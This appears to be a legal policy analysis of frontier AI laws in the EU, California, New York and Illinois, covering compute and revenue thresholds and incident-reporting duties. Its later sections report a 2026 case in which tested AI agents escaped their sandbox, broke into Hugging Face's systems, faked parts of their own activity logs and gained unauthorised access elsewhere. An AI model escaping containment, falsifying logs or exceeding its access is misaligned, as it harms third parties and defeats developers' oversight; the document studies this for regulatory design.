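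In California, a developer that departs from its framework violates the statute, even if the departure was harmless. In the EU, a signatory that departs from the code loses its easiest way of showing compliance, but it breaks the law only if it also fails to meet the Act's duties. A developer can therefore make specific commitments in the EU with less legal risk, because it may later switch to a better method and defend that choice.

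Companies that refuse to sign the code have the same duties as those that sign. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A non-signer must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". The guidelines suggest that it compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps, and they warn that it may receive more requests for information. The code therefore becomes a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. A company with unusual models or better methods may find the freedom to choose its own measures worth the extra work, but a company hoping to do less than the code requires gains little, at least if the AI Office has the staff to check.

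Incident reporting shows how far a code can reduce uncertainty. The Act requires reports "without undue delay". The code sets deadlines that depend on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

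Even with clear deadlines, a signatory may not know whether it has an incident to report. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other event in an AI *system* that "directly or indirectly" leads to serious harm, but the duty to report falls on the company that supplies the *model*. If a hospital uses another company's scheduling software, built on a frontier model, and a patient dies after the software cancels an appointment, the model's developer may never hear of it. If it does, it still has to decide whether the model contributed enough for the death to count. The deadlines run from when a developer learns that its model was involved, so this uncertainty also affects when they start. More precise deadlines cannot solve this, so the Commission would have to publish examples of what counts, or say how much developers must do to find out about harm in other companies' products.

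### What New York and Illinois copied

A second state can promulgate a copied rule cheaply because it can use the first state's drafting, hearings and negotiations. In the earlier testing example, a rule that cost $20 million to work out needed about 59 release decisions to pay for itself. If another state could copy it for $1 million, three decisions would be enough. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because developers that already follow the first state's rule save little more when a second state adopts it, although they do avoid the expense of learning a different rule.

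New York lawmakers introduced the amendment containing California's text on 6 January 2026, five days after SB 53 took effect, which was too soon to learn from how the law worked in practice. They kept several of their own provisions (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Posner's observation that legislatures mostly imitate earlier statutes fits this case. If California's definitions have gaps, the other states now share most of them.

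Most of the later states' changes tighten the text. For example, California lets a developer specify a reasonable alternative to the three-monthly schedule for risk summaries, but New York and Illinois require the state office's agreement.

New York and then Illinois changed when the deadline for reporting a safety incident starts. In California it starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company can delay it by investigating slowly. New York requires a report within 72 hours of the developer determining that an incident has occurred "or" learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. A company could argue that the "or" lets it wait for its own formal determination. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* removed that alternative and starts the 72 hours when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief.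 The Illinois deadline is still a rule, but it includes a standard, "reasonable belief", that discourages deliberate ignorance.

Illinois also seems to have borrowed from SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed. Its audit clause closely resembles that bill's, down to an assessment of the developer's internal controls and its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". Illinois added protections for the auditor's independence, such as a ban on making payment depend on the result. But SB 1047's auditor would have checked compliance with duties that included reasonable care, while the Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has published the required documents and followed its own framework. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate. If the framework promises only "appropriate" testing, the auditor will have little to check.

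Summaries of these laws can exaggerate the differences. Davis Wright Tremaine lists an anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns, with monthly updates, as one of the ways Illinois went beyond California, but AGORA's copy of California's SB 53 contains almost the same provision. New York's law leaves out whistleblower protection but requires large developers to register with the state, as Future of Privacy Forum (2026) points out. Illinois requires both whistleblower protection and registration.

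When laws are nearly identical, developers tend to follow the strictest version of each clause. According to Dougherty (2026), lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market, and few developers would withdraw a model from all of them. From January 2027, a developer whose model operates in New York will generally have to report there within 72 hours, so California's 15-day deadline will be of little use to it. New York's requirement for a detailed framework could have the same effect, because a company is unlikely to write a separate, vague one for California.

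States may also copy from the European Union. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer as complying if it had a suitable safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU Act. Illinois would then have detailed requirements with almost no drafting work, but the people revising them would answer to European institutions.

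### Federal law

The United States has no federal statute that replaces these laws. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues described the federal government as still grappling with the same questions that California faces. According to IAPP, a December 2025 executive order is meant to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so developers have to keep complying unless Congress or a court intervenes.

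If Congress passes an equivalent law, all three states would let developers comply with it instead, but they differ in how much of the state law it could replace. In California and New York, the federal requirement can replace only the state's rules on incident reporting, so a developer would still have to publish and follow its framework. In Illinois, the federal requirement can replace the whole act, but only if it deals with catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways and requires outside audits at least as strict as the state's.

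"Substantially equivalent" is a standard, and each state's agency decides whether a federal requirement meets it. Once an agency has designated a federal requirement, a developer that chooses this route knows which text to follow and violates state law if it doesn't follow it. The states would again be copying, this time from Congress or a federal agency. Congress could also displace the state laws entirely, with or without an equivalent replacement.

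## Numerical thresholds for deciding who is covered

Every duty in these laws, precise or vague, applies only to certain developers, and legislators have used numerical thresholds to define which ones. The main threshold is for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The state laws also set a threshold for annual revenue. These thresholds are the closest thing in AI law to a precise rule like a speed limit of 55 miles per hour.

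| Law | Training compute | Revenue in the previous calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | No threshold |
| California | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500m |
| New York | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500m |
| Illinois | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500m |

The state compute threshold is ten times the EU's. In the three states, a developer that crosses only the compute threshold has the lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about each new model and reporting incidents. It must write and follow a framework only if it also crosses the revenue threshold. The EU threshold is a presumptive rule, because a developer may try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The state laws do not allow developers to make that argument.

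### Why lawmakers chose compute and revenue

A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training. In an invented example, a company plans to run 100,000 chips for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run will take

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 million ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations,

which is just over the state line. The state laws apply as soon as a company begins such a run, if it intends to use that much. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that governments can therefore require a risk assessment before training starts, while smaller developers escape the burden.

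According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 draft of the bill said that a good definition should let developers tell before training whether the law applies to them, be simple, and let outsiders check the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that regulators have no independent technical means of verifying the figures developers report.

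Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, has tried to estimate training compute from outside the companies. It identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, but had high-precision estimates for only nine of them. For many of the others, it inferred compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. When Epoch tried the method on Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it got 1.5 × 10²⁵, which wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

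Revenue is easier to check, because companies already keep accounts. Legislators first proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare start-ups, then raised it to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a large company can't avoid coverage by moving its AI research into a small subsidiary. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no product could train the world's most capable model without having to write a framework. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing company whose revenue jumps from $300 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

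California's legislature kept promulgation costs very low by copying the figure of 10²⁶, but the figure was a guess that nobody had derived from evidence of danger. It matches the reporting threshold in the now-revoked 2023 executive order on AI, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* observes, and SB 1047 used it too. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, found no research suggesting that models above this threshold are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most of SB 1047's supporters had defended it as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

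### How well the lines fit

Brookings also states that no current model meets the state threshold and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Both claims were already wrong when California enacted SB 53. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and even GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about a fifth of the threshold. In September 2026, the largest training run Epoch knew of was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

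| Threshold | First known model above it | Latest figure | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (EU) | GPT-4, March 2023 | 33 in mid-2025, plus 22 uncertain cases | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10²⁶ (three states) | Grok-3, February 2025 | "Only a handful" in July 2026 | About 30 by the start of 2027, 235 by 2030 |

The EU forecast comes from GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that developers announced about two models a month trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP during 2024. If that pace had continued after mid-2025, the total would now be around 70.

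The figures for the state threshold are less certain. The "handful" is a law firm's description, not a count, and comes from Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The forecast, from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), has a wide range, with about 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030 in its slower scenario, and about 80 and 528 in its faster one. If only a handful existed last July, the slower scenario looks closer so far, although developers may have trained large models without publishing enough detail for anyone to notice. Epoch also counts a base model and its later variants as one model, which a regulator might not do.

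The 33 models above the EU threshold came from only twelve developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco and the French start-up Mistral. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Under SB 53, revenue matters only once a company has crossed the compute threshold, so the estimate can't be right if no model meets that threshold. The number is plausible in itself, though, and Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten. The public evidence that a company has crossed the compute threshold is strongest for xAI. Epoch estimates that training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, but the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10²⁵, which would put the model below SB 53's threshold.

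The EU line is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, like the age limit for pilots. Inflection-2, a long-outdated model from 2023, took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is right at the line. OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below it. Yet o1-mini could outperform many of the largest models of its time in mathematics and programming, and o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both a few months after o1 came out.

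### How a threshold goes stale

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a capability needs *C* operations today and this requirement falls by a factor of *g* a year, then after *t* years it needs *C* / *g*ᵗ. It drops below a threshold *T* after

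log(*C* / *T*) / log(*g*) years.

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about as many as were used to train Grok 4. The table shows how soon another developer could reproduce the capability while staying below each threshold. The middle row uses an illustrative rate between the two estimates.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after one year | Time until below 10²⁶ | Time until below 10²⁵ |
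|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 18 months | 43 months |
| 10× | 5 × 10²⁵ | 8 months | 20 months |
| 60× | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 months | 11 months |

Even at the slowest rate, the state threshold would stop covering models with this capability in a year and a half. Rivals do catch up quickly in practice. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on its measure of cyber abilities, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six or seven months earlier, though that finding doesn't show how much compute Z.ai used.

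Whether lawmakers should raise or lower the threshold depends on what they want it to cover. To keep covering models with a particular capability, they have to lower it as training becomes more efficient. But the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are far from the frontier. To cover only the frontier, lawmakers have to raise it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ for roughly this reason. After two years, a threshold of 10²⁶ would need to fall to 1.1 × 10²⁵ to follow the capability at the slowest rate of efficiency gain, or rise to 2.5 × 10²⁷ to follow the frontier. These differ by a factor of 225. Lawmakers' concern with catastrophic risk in SB 53 favours the lower number, while their concern for small developers favours the higher one.

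Distillation opens another gap, because a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one and get much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's original bill treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, according to the New York State Senate. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) leaves this out of its definition. It does count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a developer adds to an existing model, and the Illinois General Assembly used the same wording. But a distilled model is usually a new, smaller model, so one trained with 10²⁴ operations would probably fall outside both laws. If the large model's developer did the distilling, it would still have duties for its larger models, but a different company might have none.

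Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made this approach prominent. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the EU threshold ignores computation at the time of use, and suggests that enough of this computation might allow a model trained with 10²⁴ operations to match a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶. These figures are illustrative, but the gap between training computation and capability is probably widening, since Epoch found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Adding computation at the time of use to the threshold would not work well, because a developer can't know in advance how much people will use a model, and a popular weak model would soon overtake a powerful one that few people used.

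Even the count of training operations depends on definitions. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model on data that another model used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to generate. The total exceeds the state threshold only if generating the data counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about training runs that fail and restart, and about models that continue to learn while people use them. They warn that states with identical thresholds could resolve these questions differently. A numerical threshold was supposed to make legal advice unnecessary, but developers near it will need advice until a regulator publishes guidance, which could settle most of these questions.

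Brookings mentions a worry that companies will deliberately stay just under the thresholds. The leading developers have little reason to do so, because keeping a model below 10²⁶ operations could cost them far more in lost business than complying with the duties would. A smaller company has more reason to do so if it could manage without the last few per cent of its planned training.

### Changing the number

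The obvious remedy is to let an agency update the threshold. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General redefine a "large developer" by January 2027 and every year after that, but legislators had removed this power by September. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature must pass a new law to adopt them. The first reports with recommendations are due in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a model with the capability in the earlier example will fall below the state threshold well before most of these reports arrive.

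The deleted power would have solved only part of the problem, because it was better suited to updating the definition as the frontier advanced than to covering smaller developers as dangerous capabilities spread to them. The draft required the Attorney General to keep the definition aimed at well-resourced developers at the frontier. If smaller or less advanced developers turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General could only report this to the legislature with a proposal.

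*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the European Commission can change the EU threshold and add benchmarks through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without full parliamentary approval. This makes revision easier, which strengthens the case for a rule in Kaplow's model. But the Commission needs staff who can tell when the threshold needs changing, and developers will lobby over every change. The Commission might also lower the threshold during a training run that began below it. Applying each new threshold only to runs that begin after it is published would solve that problem.

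A legislature could also write a rule that updates itself, for example by covering any model that uses more than a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. In Epoch's median forecast, about 11 notable models exceed such a threshold in 2030, compared with 235 above a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers often don't know how much compute their rivals use, so the regulator would have to publish the threshold each year. This rule would also fail to cover dangerous models trained with little compute even sooner than a fixed threshold would.

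### Designating individual models

The AI Act pairs its threshold of 10²⁵ with a standard. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above it. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists criteria such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users, but does not weight them.

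The Commission's power to designate models could bring in a distilled model or a strong reasoning model that falls below the threshold. It reduces predictability less than most standards do, because a developer takes on the additional duties only once the Commission has designated its model, and so doesn't have to guess beforehand whether it is breaking them. But the Commission first has to notice the model and gather evidence about it, and by then the developer may have released it. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies.

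### Covering companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on a company's spending rather than on its models. Their sample text applies to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this to financial regulation, where many duties depend on an institution's size because financial products change too quickly to base the duties on them.

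A law that covered companies based on their spending would apply to a start-up with $5 billion from investors and no revenue, once it spent enough. It could also address risks that don't depend on the size of any single model. A company might run hundreds of small models together, or fail to protect a research secret that would let a thief build a dangerous model. The state laws partly take this approach by considering revenue, but a company must still train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations to be covered, and most of the duties concern only models of that size.

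A spending threshold would also become outdated, though more slowly than a compute threshold. According to Epoch, the cost of training the largest models grows about 2.4-fold a year, while the compute used to train them grows roughly fivefold. If research spending grew as fast as training costs, a company now at a tenth of the spending threshold would cross it in about 2.6 years. A company at a tenth of a compute threshold would cross it in about 1.4 years if its compute grew fivefold a year.

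Spending is also hard to define. The sample text covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building models whose abilities are comparable to typical human cognition, which puts a standard inside the rule. A company near the $1 billion threshold could argue that some of its engineers work on ordinary products, but such disputes should be rare because few companies will be that close to it. A more serious problem is that a developer could reach a dangerous capability for $200 million and not be covered. This becomes more likely every year as compute requirements fall, and only something like the Commission's power of designation would cover such a developer.

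### Why not name the danger itself?

All these numbers are proxies for what lawmakers care about. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticises AI security policy for defining the frontier by inputs such as training compute rather than by what models do in real operations. A statute could instead apply to any developer whose model has "dangerous capabilities".

The July draft of SB 53 shows how hard it would be to use that phrase to decide who is covered. The draft used the phrase only in defining catastrophic risk, and defined it to include the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Read literally, this describes any model that can write a convincing phishing email, so using it as a coverage test would cover many small developers. Under a narrower reading, coverage would depend on how much assistance a court thought was enough.

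Under a threshold based on capabilities, developers would also find out too late whether the law covers them. A company can calculate its compute before training, but it may not know what a model can do until after training, and the answer depends on how skilfully the model is tested. Two companies could therefore train equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions about whether the law applied to them.

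Ball and Ramakrishnan's strongest objection is that a trigger based on capabilities would discourage testing. A developer that tested for dangerous capabilities and found them would become subject to the whole law, while one that never tested could say it knew of none. Since these laws are largely meant to make developers test, the duty to do so has to apply before anyone knows the result. Capabilities are more useful later, when a developer already covered by the law has to decide which safeguards a model needs.

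## An incident that a precise reporting duty did not cover

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. SB 53, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, had been in force for six months. According to the state office that receives those reports, the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

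According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. Hugging Face had disclosed a breach on 16 July (KQED, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

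Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

### The definition, clause by clause

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, according to AGORA's copy of the statute:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
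2. There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. A developer suffers a "loss of control" over a frontier model, with "death or bodily injury" as the result.
4. A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The behaviour must be of a kind that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and it does not count if the developer was running a test meant to provoke it.

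The clause on weights did not apply, because the attack targeted Hugging Face's systems, not OpenAI's weights, and nobody was reported hurt.

The clause on catastrophic risk came closer to covering the break-in, which fits two items on the statute's list of dangerous conduct: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But a catastrophic risk must also be a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Published accounts of the break-in describe nothing on that scale.

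The incident involved a loss of control, but it did not have to be reported because no one was injured. If the same agents had broken into a hospital's systems and one patient had been injured as a result, OpenAI would have had to file a report. The developer's mistakes could have been identical in both cases, so the injury requirement makes the duty to report depend partly on luck.

The deception clause is the hardest to dismiss. It contains the law's only exclusion for evaluations, which covers only an evaluation designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. According to Mission Local, METR, a non-profit that investigated the incident, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks a good deal like subverting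 the developer's monitoring.

OpenAI's duty to report under that clause therefore depends on whether the behaviour showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk. That phrase is a standard inside a rule, and it could support either answer. The agents concealed part of a large attack on another company, but they were apparently only trying to get the answers to a test. METR's findings came out in late August, after Snow had spoken. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't settle what the deception clause requires.

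So the definition was highly predictable where it required an injury and much less so where it depended on risk. A cautious developer could have reported the faked logs, but one that preferred not to report them had a respectable argument, and the responsible agency appeared to agree with it.

### A gap that legislators chose

California's legislators foresaw a model escaping control, unlike the Congress that failed to foresee MP3 players, but they still narrowed the reporting duty. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, amendments to the bill in 2025 limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a forum summary, also traces the condition of death or bodily injury to late amendments. An earlier press release on the California State Senate website said the bill would require reports of "major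 cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" and did not mention injury.

Mahoney and Sanchirico's lobbying model would predict this change, since the companies that had to file the reports gained most from narrowing them. KQED says that legislators softened the bill to overcome industry opposition, but this doesn't show that a company asked for this particular amendment. Legislators may instead have wanted to spare a small office from reading about every failed experiment.

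The law's review process won't close this gap. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the Department of Technology's yearly review covers only the three definitions that determine which models and developers the law applies to. Nobody has a statutory duty to check whether the definition of a critical safety incident still works.

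### Second thoughts from the law's author and its subject

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told KQED in July that SB 53 was still a strong law. By September he considered the loss of SB 1047 a mistake, and told Mission Local that it would have covered the incident. This is plausible, because SB 1047 made an incident reportable if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, for instance because a model acted on its own, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI could still have disputed how much the risk had increased. Wiener was also running for Congress on his record of AI legislation, and won the seat in November, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*.

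OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California on 21 August to strengthen it. It wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and "compromise the third party’s confidential information" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

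The request for monitoring matters because a deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident does not cover incidents the developer never notices, and OpenAI had needed Hugging Face to tell it about this one. The request may also be partly self-interested. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who thought that expensive new requirements could also protect OpenAI from competitors with fewer resources. OpenAI had said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

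### What general law could reach

Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation by early September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, both much older than frontier AI.

The Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law are both mostly standards. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is "unlawful" if it violates another law, which may be a rule, but a court has to decide what is "unfair". Public nuisance law covers unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares, and courts developed it for problems like polluted water and blocked roads. Neither law specified how securely a developer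 must isolate a model during testing.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, missed or ignored signs of trouble in the preceding weeks, and misled the public about its safeguards. The allegations resemble an ordinary negligence case, and they show why a standard is attractive, since the state could sue over conduct that no legislator had described in advance.

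According to Boone, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its contacts with the Attorney General's office. If every developer has the same problem, OpenAI might be able to cite industry practice as evidence that it was no more careless than its competitors. But courts can find a whole industry careless, and hindsight bias could make this court more willing to do so after a successful attack.

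The remedies are as hard to predict as the liability. Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and to make it give up profits from them. The state is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The amount per violation is as precise as a rule, but the total depends on what counts as one violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 occasions as one violation each, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted each misled customer, and there were a million of them (an invented number), the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

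On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under a different law, California's computer crime statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The statute forbids anyone to "knowingly and without permission" access a computer system, so it is general in scope but fairly close to a rule. A separate California law, in force since January 2026, bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The non-profit probably still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, which is difficult if the company found out only afterwards.

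After the state sued, Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The lawsuit remains undecided, and a settlement could leave the legal questions as open as they were in July.

### Breaking one's own promises

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. A court can assess this kind of claim more easily than a claim that testing was unreasonable, because the company has written down what it planned to do. The claim is easier still to assess if the policy is in a developer's published framework, because SB 53 makes the framework binding.

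In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as posing a high cybersecurity risk. The group read the framework as requiring safeguards against misbehaviour by any such model, while OpenAI maintained that the requirement applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. Unlike the Hugging Face case, this allegation did not depend on there being a victim or on a theory of nuisance. The dispute was over the narrower, though evidently not simple, question of what a few sentences OpenAI had written meant.

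### What the missing report would have changed

A legal duty to report might have added little in the Hugging Face break-in itself, because OpenAI told the public within days of learning what had happened, well inside California's 15-day deadline. The gap in the reporting duty probably mattered more for what came before and after the break-in.

Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. If a broader duty had applied, and OpenAI had understood what was happening, the state might have learned of the problem before July. Officials could then have asked how the company was isolating its models while there was still time to prevent the larger attack.

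Once the state investigated, it struggled to get information. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that was also demanding transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A reporting duty would have given Bonta some of this information without a dispute over each document. He could sue under general law, but only after someone had discovered grounds to do so.

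Relying on general law alone may also discourage developers from disclosing incidents. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident and faced a lawsuit four months later. As KQED pointed out in July, other developers' silence did not prove that their models had stayed contained. A company with a similar incident and no duty to report it could reasonably conclude that disclosure is dangerous. SB 53 reduces this problem for the incidents it covers by exempting the reports from the state's public records law, although the Attorney General may still see them.

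One incident can't show how often the definition excludes serious events. This one attracted attention partly because the definition excluded it, and any reports that developers have filed are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027. These will give a better idea of whether the duty produces useful reports, but they will probably omit the Hugging Face break-in.

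### Would a broader duty flood the agency?

The Office of Emergency Services reasonably argues that not every incident should be reportable. Agents often misbehave in testing, and an official who receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook the serious one. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in November against five developers, cites reports that companies were investigating "dozens, then hundreds, then thousands" of attacks and similar losses of control.

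There are better figures for OpenAI. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that, besides the 80 or so losses of control during testing, the company said on 30 September that it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations. It sent them where a model had bypassed an outsider's security controls, might have impaired an online service, or had otherwise harmed an outsider's website or service. Several notices may concern the same event, so there may have been fewer than 100 events.

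Suppose six developers each had 100 such events a year, and an official needed two hours to read each report and decide whether to follow it up. That would take 1,200 hours a year, less than one full-time job. 5,000 reports would take 10,000 hours, or five to six people. A state that wants to know whether AI companies can control their models could afford even this, though the officials would need enough technical knowledge to recognise the reports that matter.

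The flooding argument is therefore good against a duty to report every malfunction within 15 days, but weak against a duty limited to events that affect outsiders or defeat a developer's main controls. A legislature could also sort events by urgency. Developers would report each serious event promptly, and could count and briefly describe the rest in the summaries of internal risk that the largest developers already send every three months. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat both getting enough serious incidents reported and deciding which incident information deserves attention as design problems for the state.

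### Adding to the list or adding a general clause

The simplest repair is to add the missed event to the list, as OpenAI proposed. Developers would know fairly well what to report, and the clause would be easy to draft because the incident already provides an example. But the new clause may fit the last incident too closely.

The alternative is a residual clause, which might require developers to report any other event in which a frontier model escapes its developer's control, if a reasonable developer would see the event as a serious warning of catastrophic risk. The table applies both versions to the Hugging Face break-in and four other events that the press or the two complaints describe. The answers are interpretations of the proposed wording, and a court could disagree with some of them.

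| Event | OpenAI's proposed wording | Residual clause |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Covered | Covered |
| Unauthorised access to an Australian government health database | Covered | Probably covered |
| Hijacking of a German website | Covered only if it could expose confidential information | Probably covered |
| Agents gaining administrator access to OpenAI's own systems | Not covered, because no third party is involved | Covered |
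| False report to the Philadelphia police | Probably not covered | Unclear |

OpenAI's wording leaves out the event inside its own systems, which may be the most alarming of the five. An agent that controls its developer's infrastructure could interfere with the monitoring meant to detect it. The deception clause might already cover such an event, but only if the agent used deception and the state accepted that the risk had materially increased.

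The proposed clause is also narrower than the test OpenAI later used for its own notices. The clause covers conduct only if it could both bypass security controls and compromise confidential information, whereas bypassing the controls was enough for a notice. OpenAI applied the broader test to its own records within a few months, so legislators have little reason to accept the narrower one.

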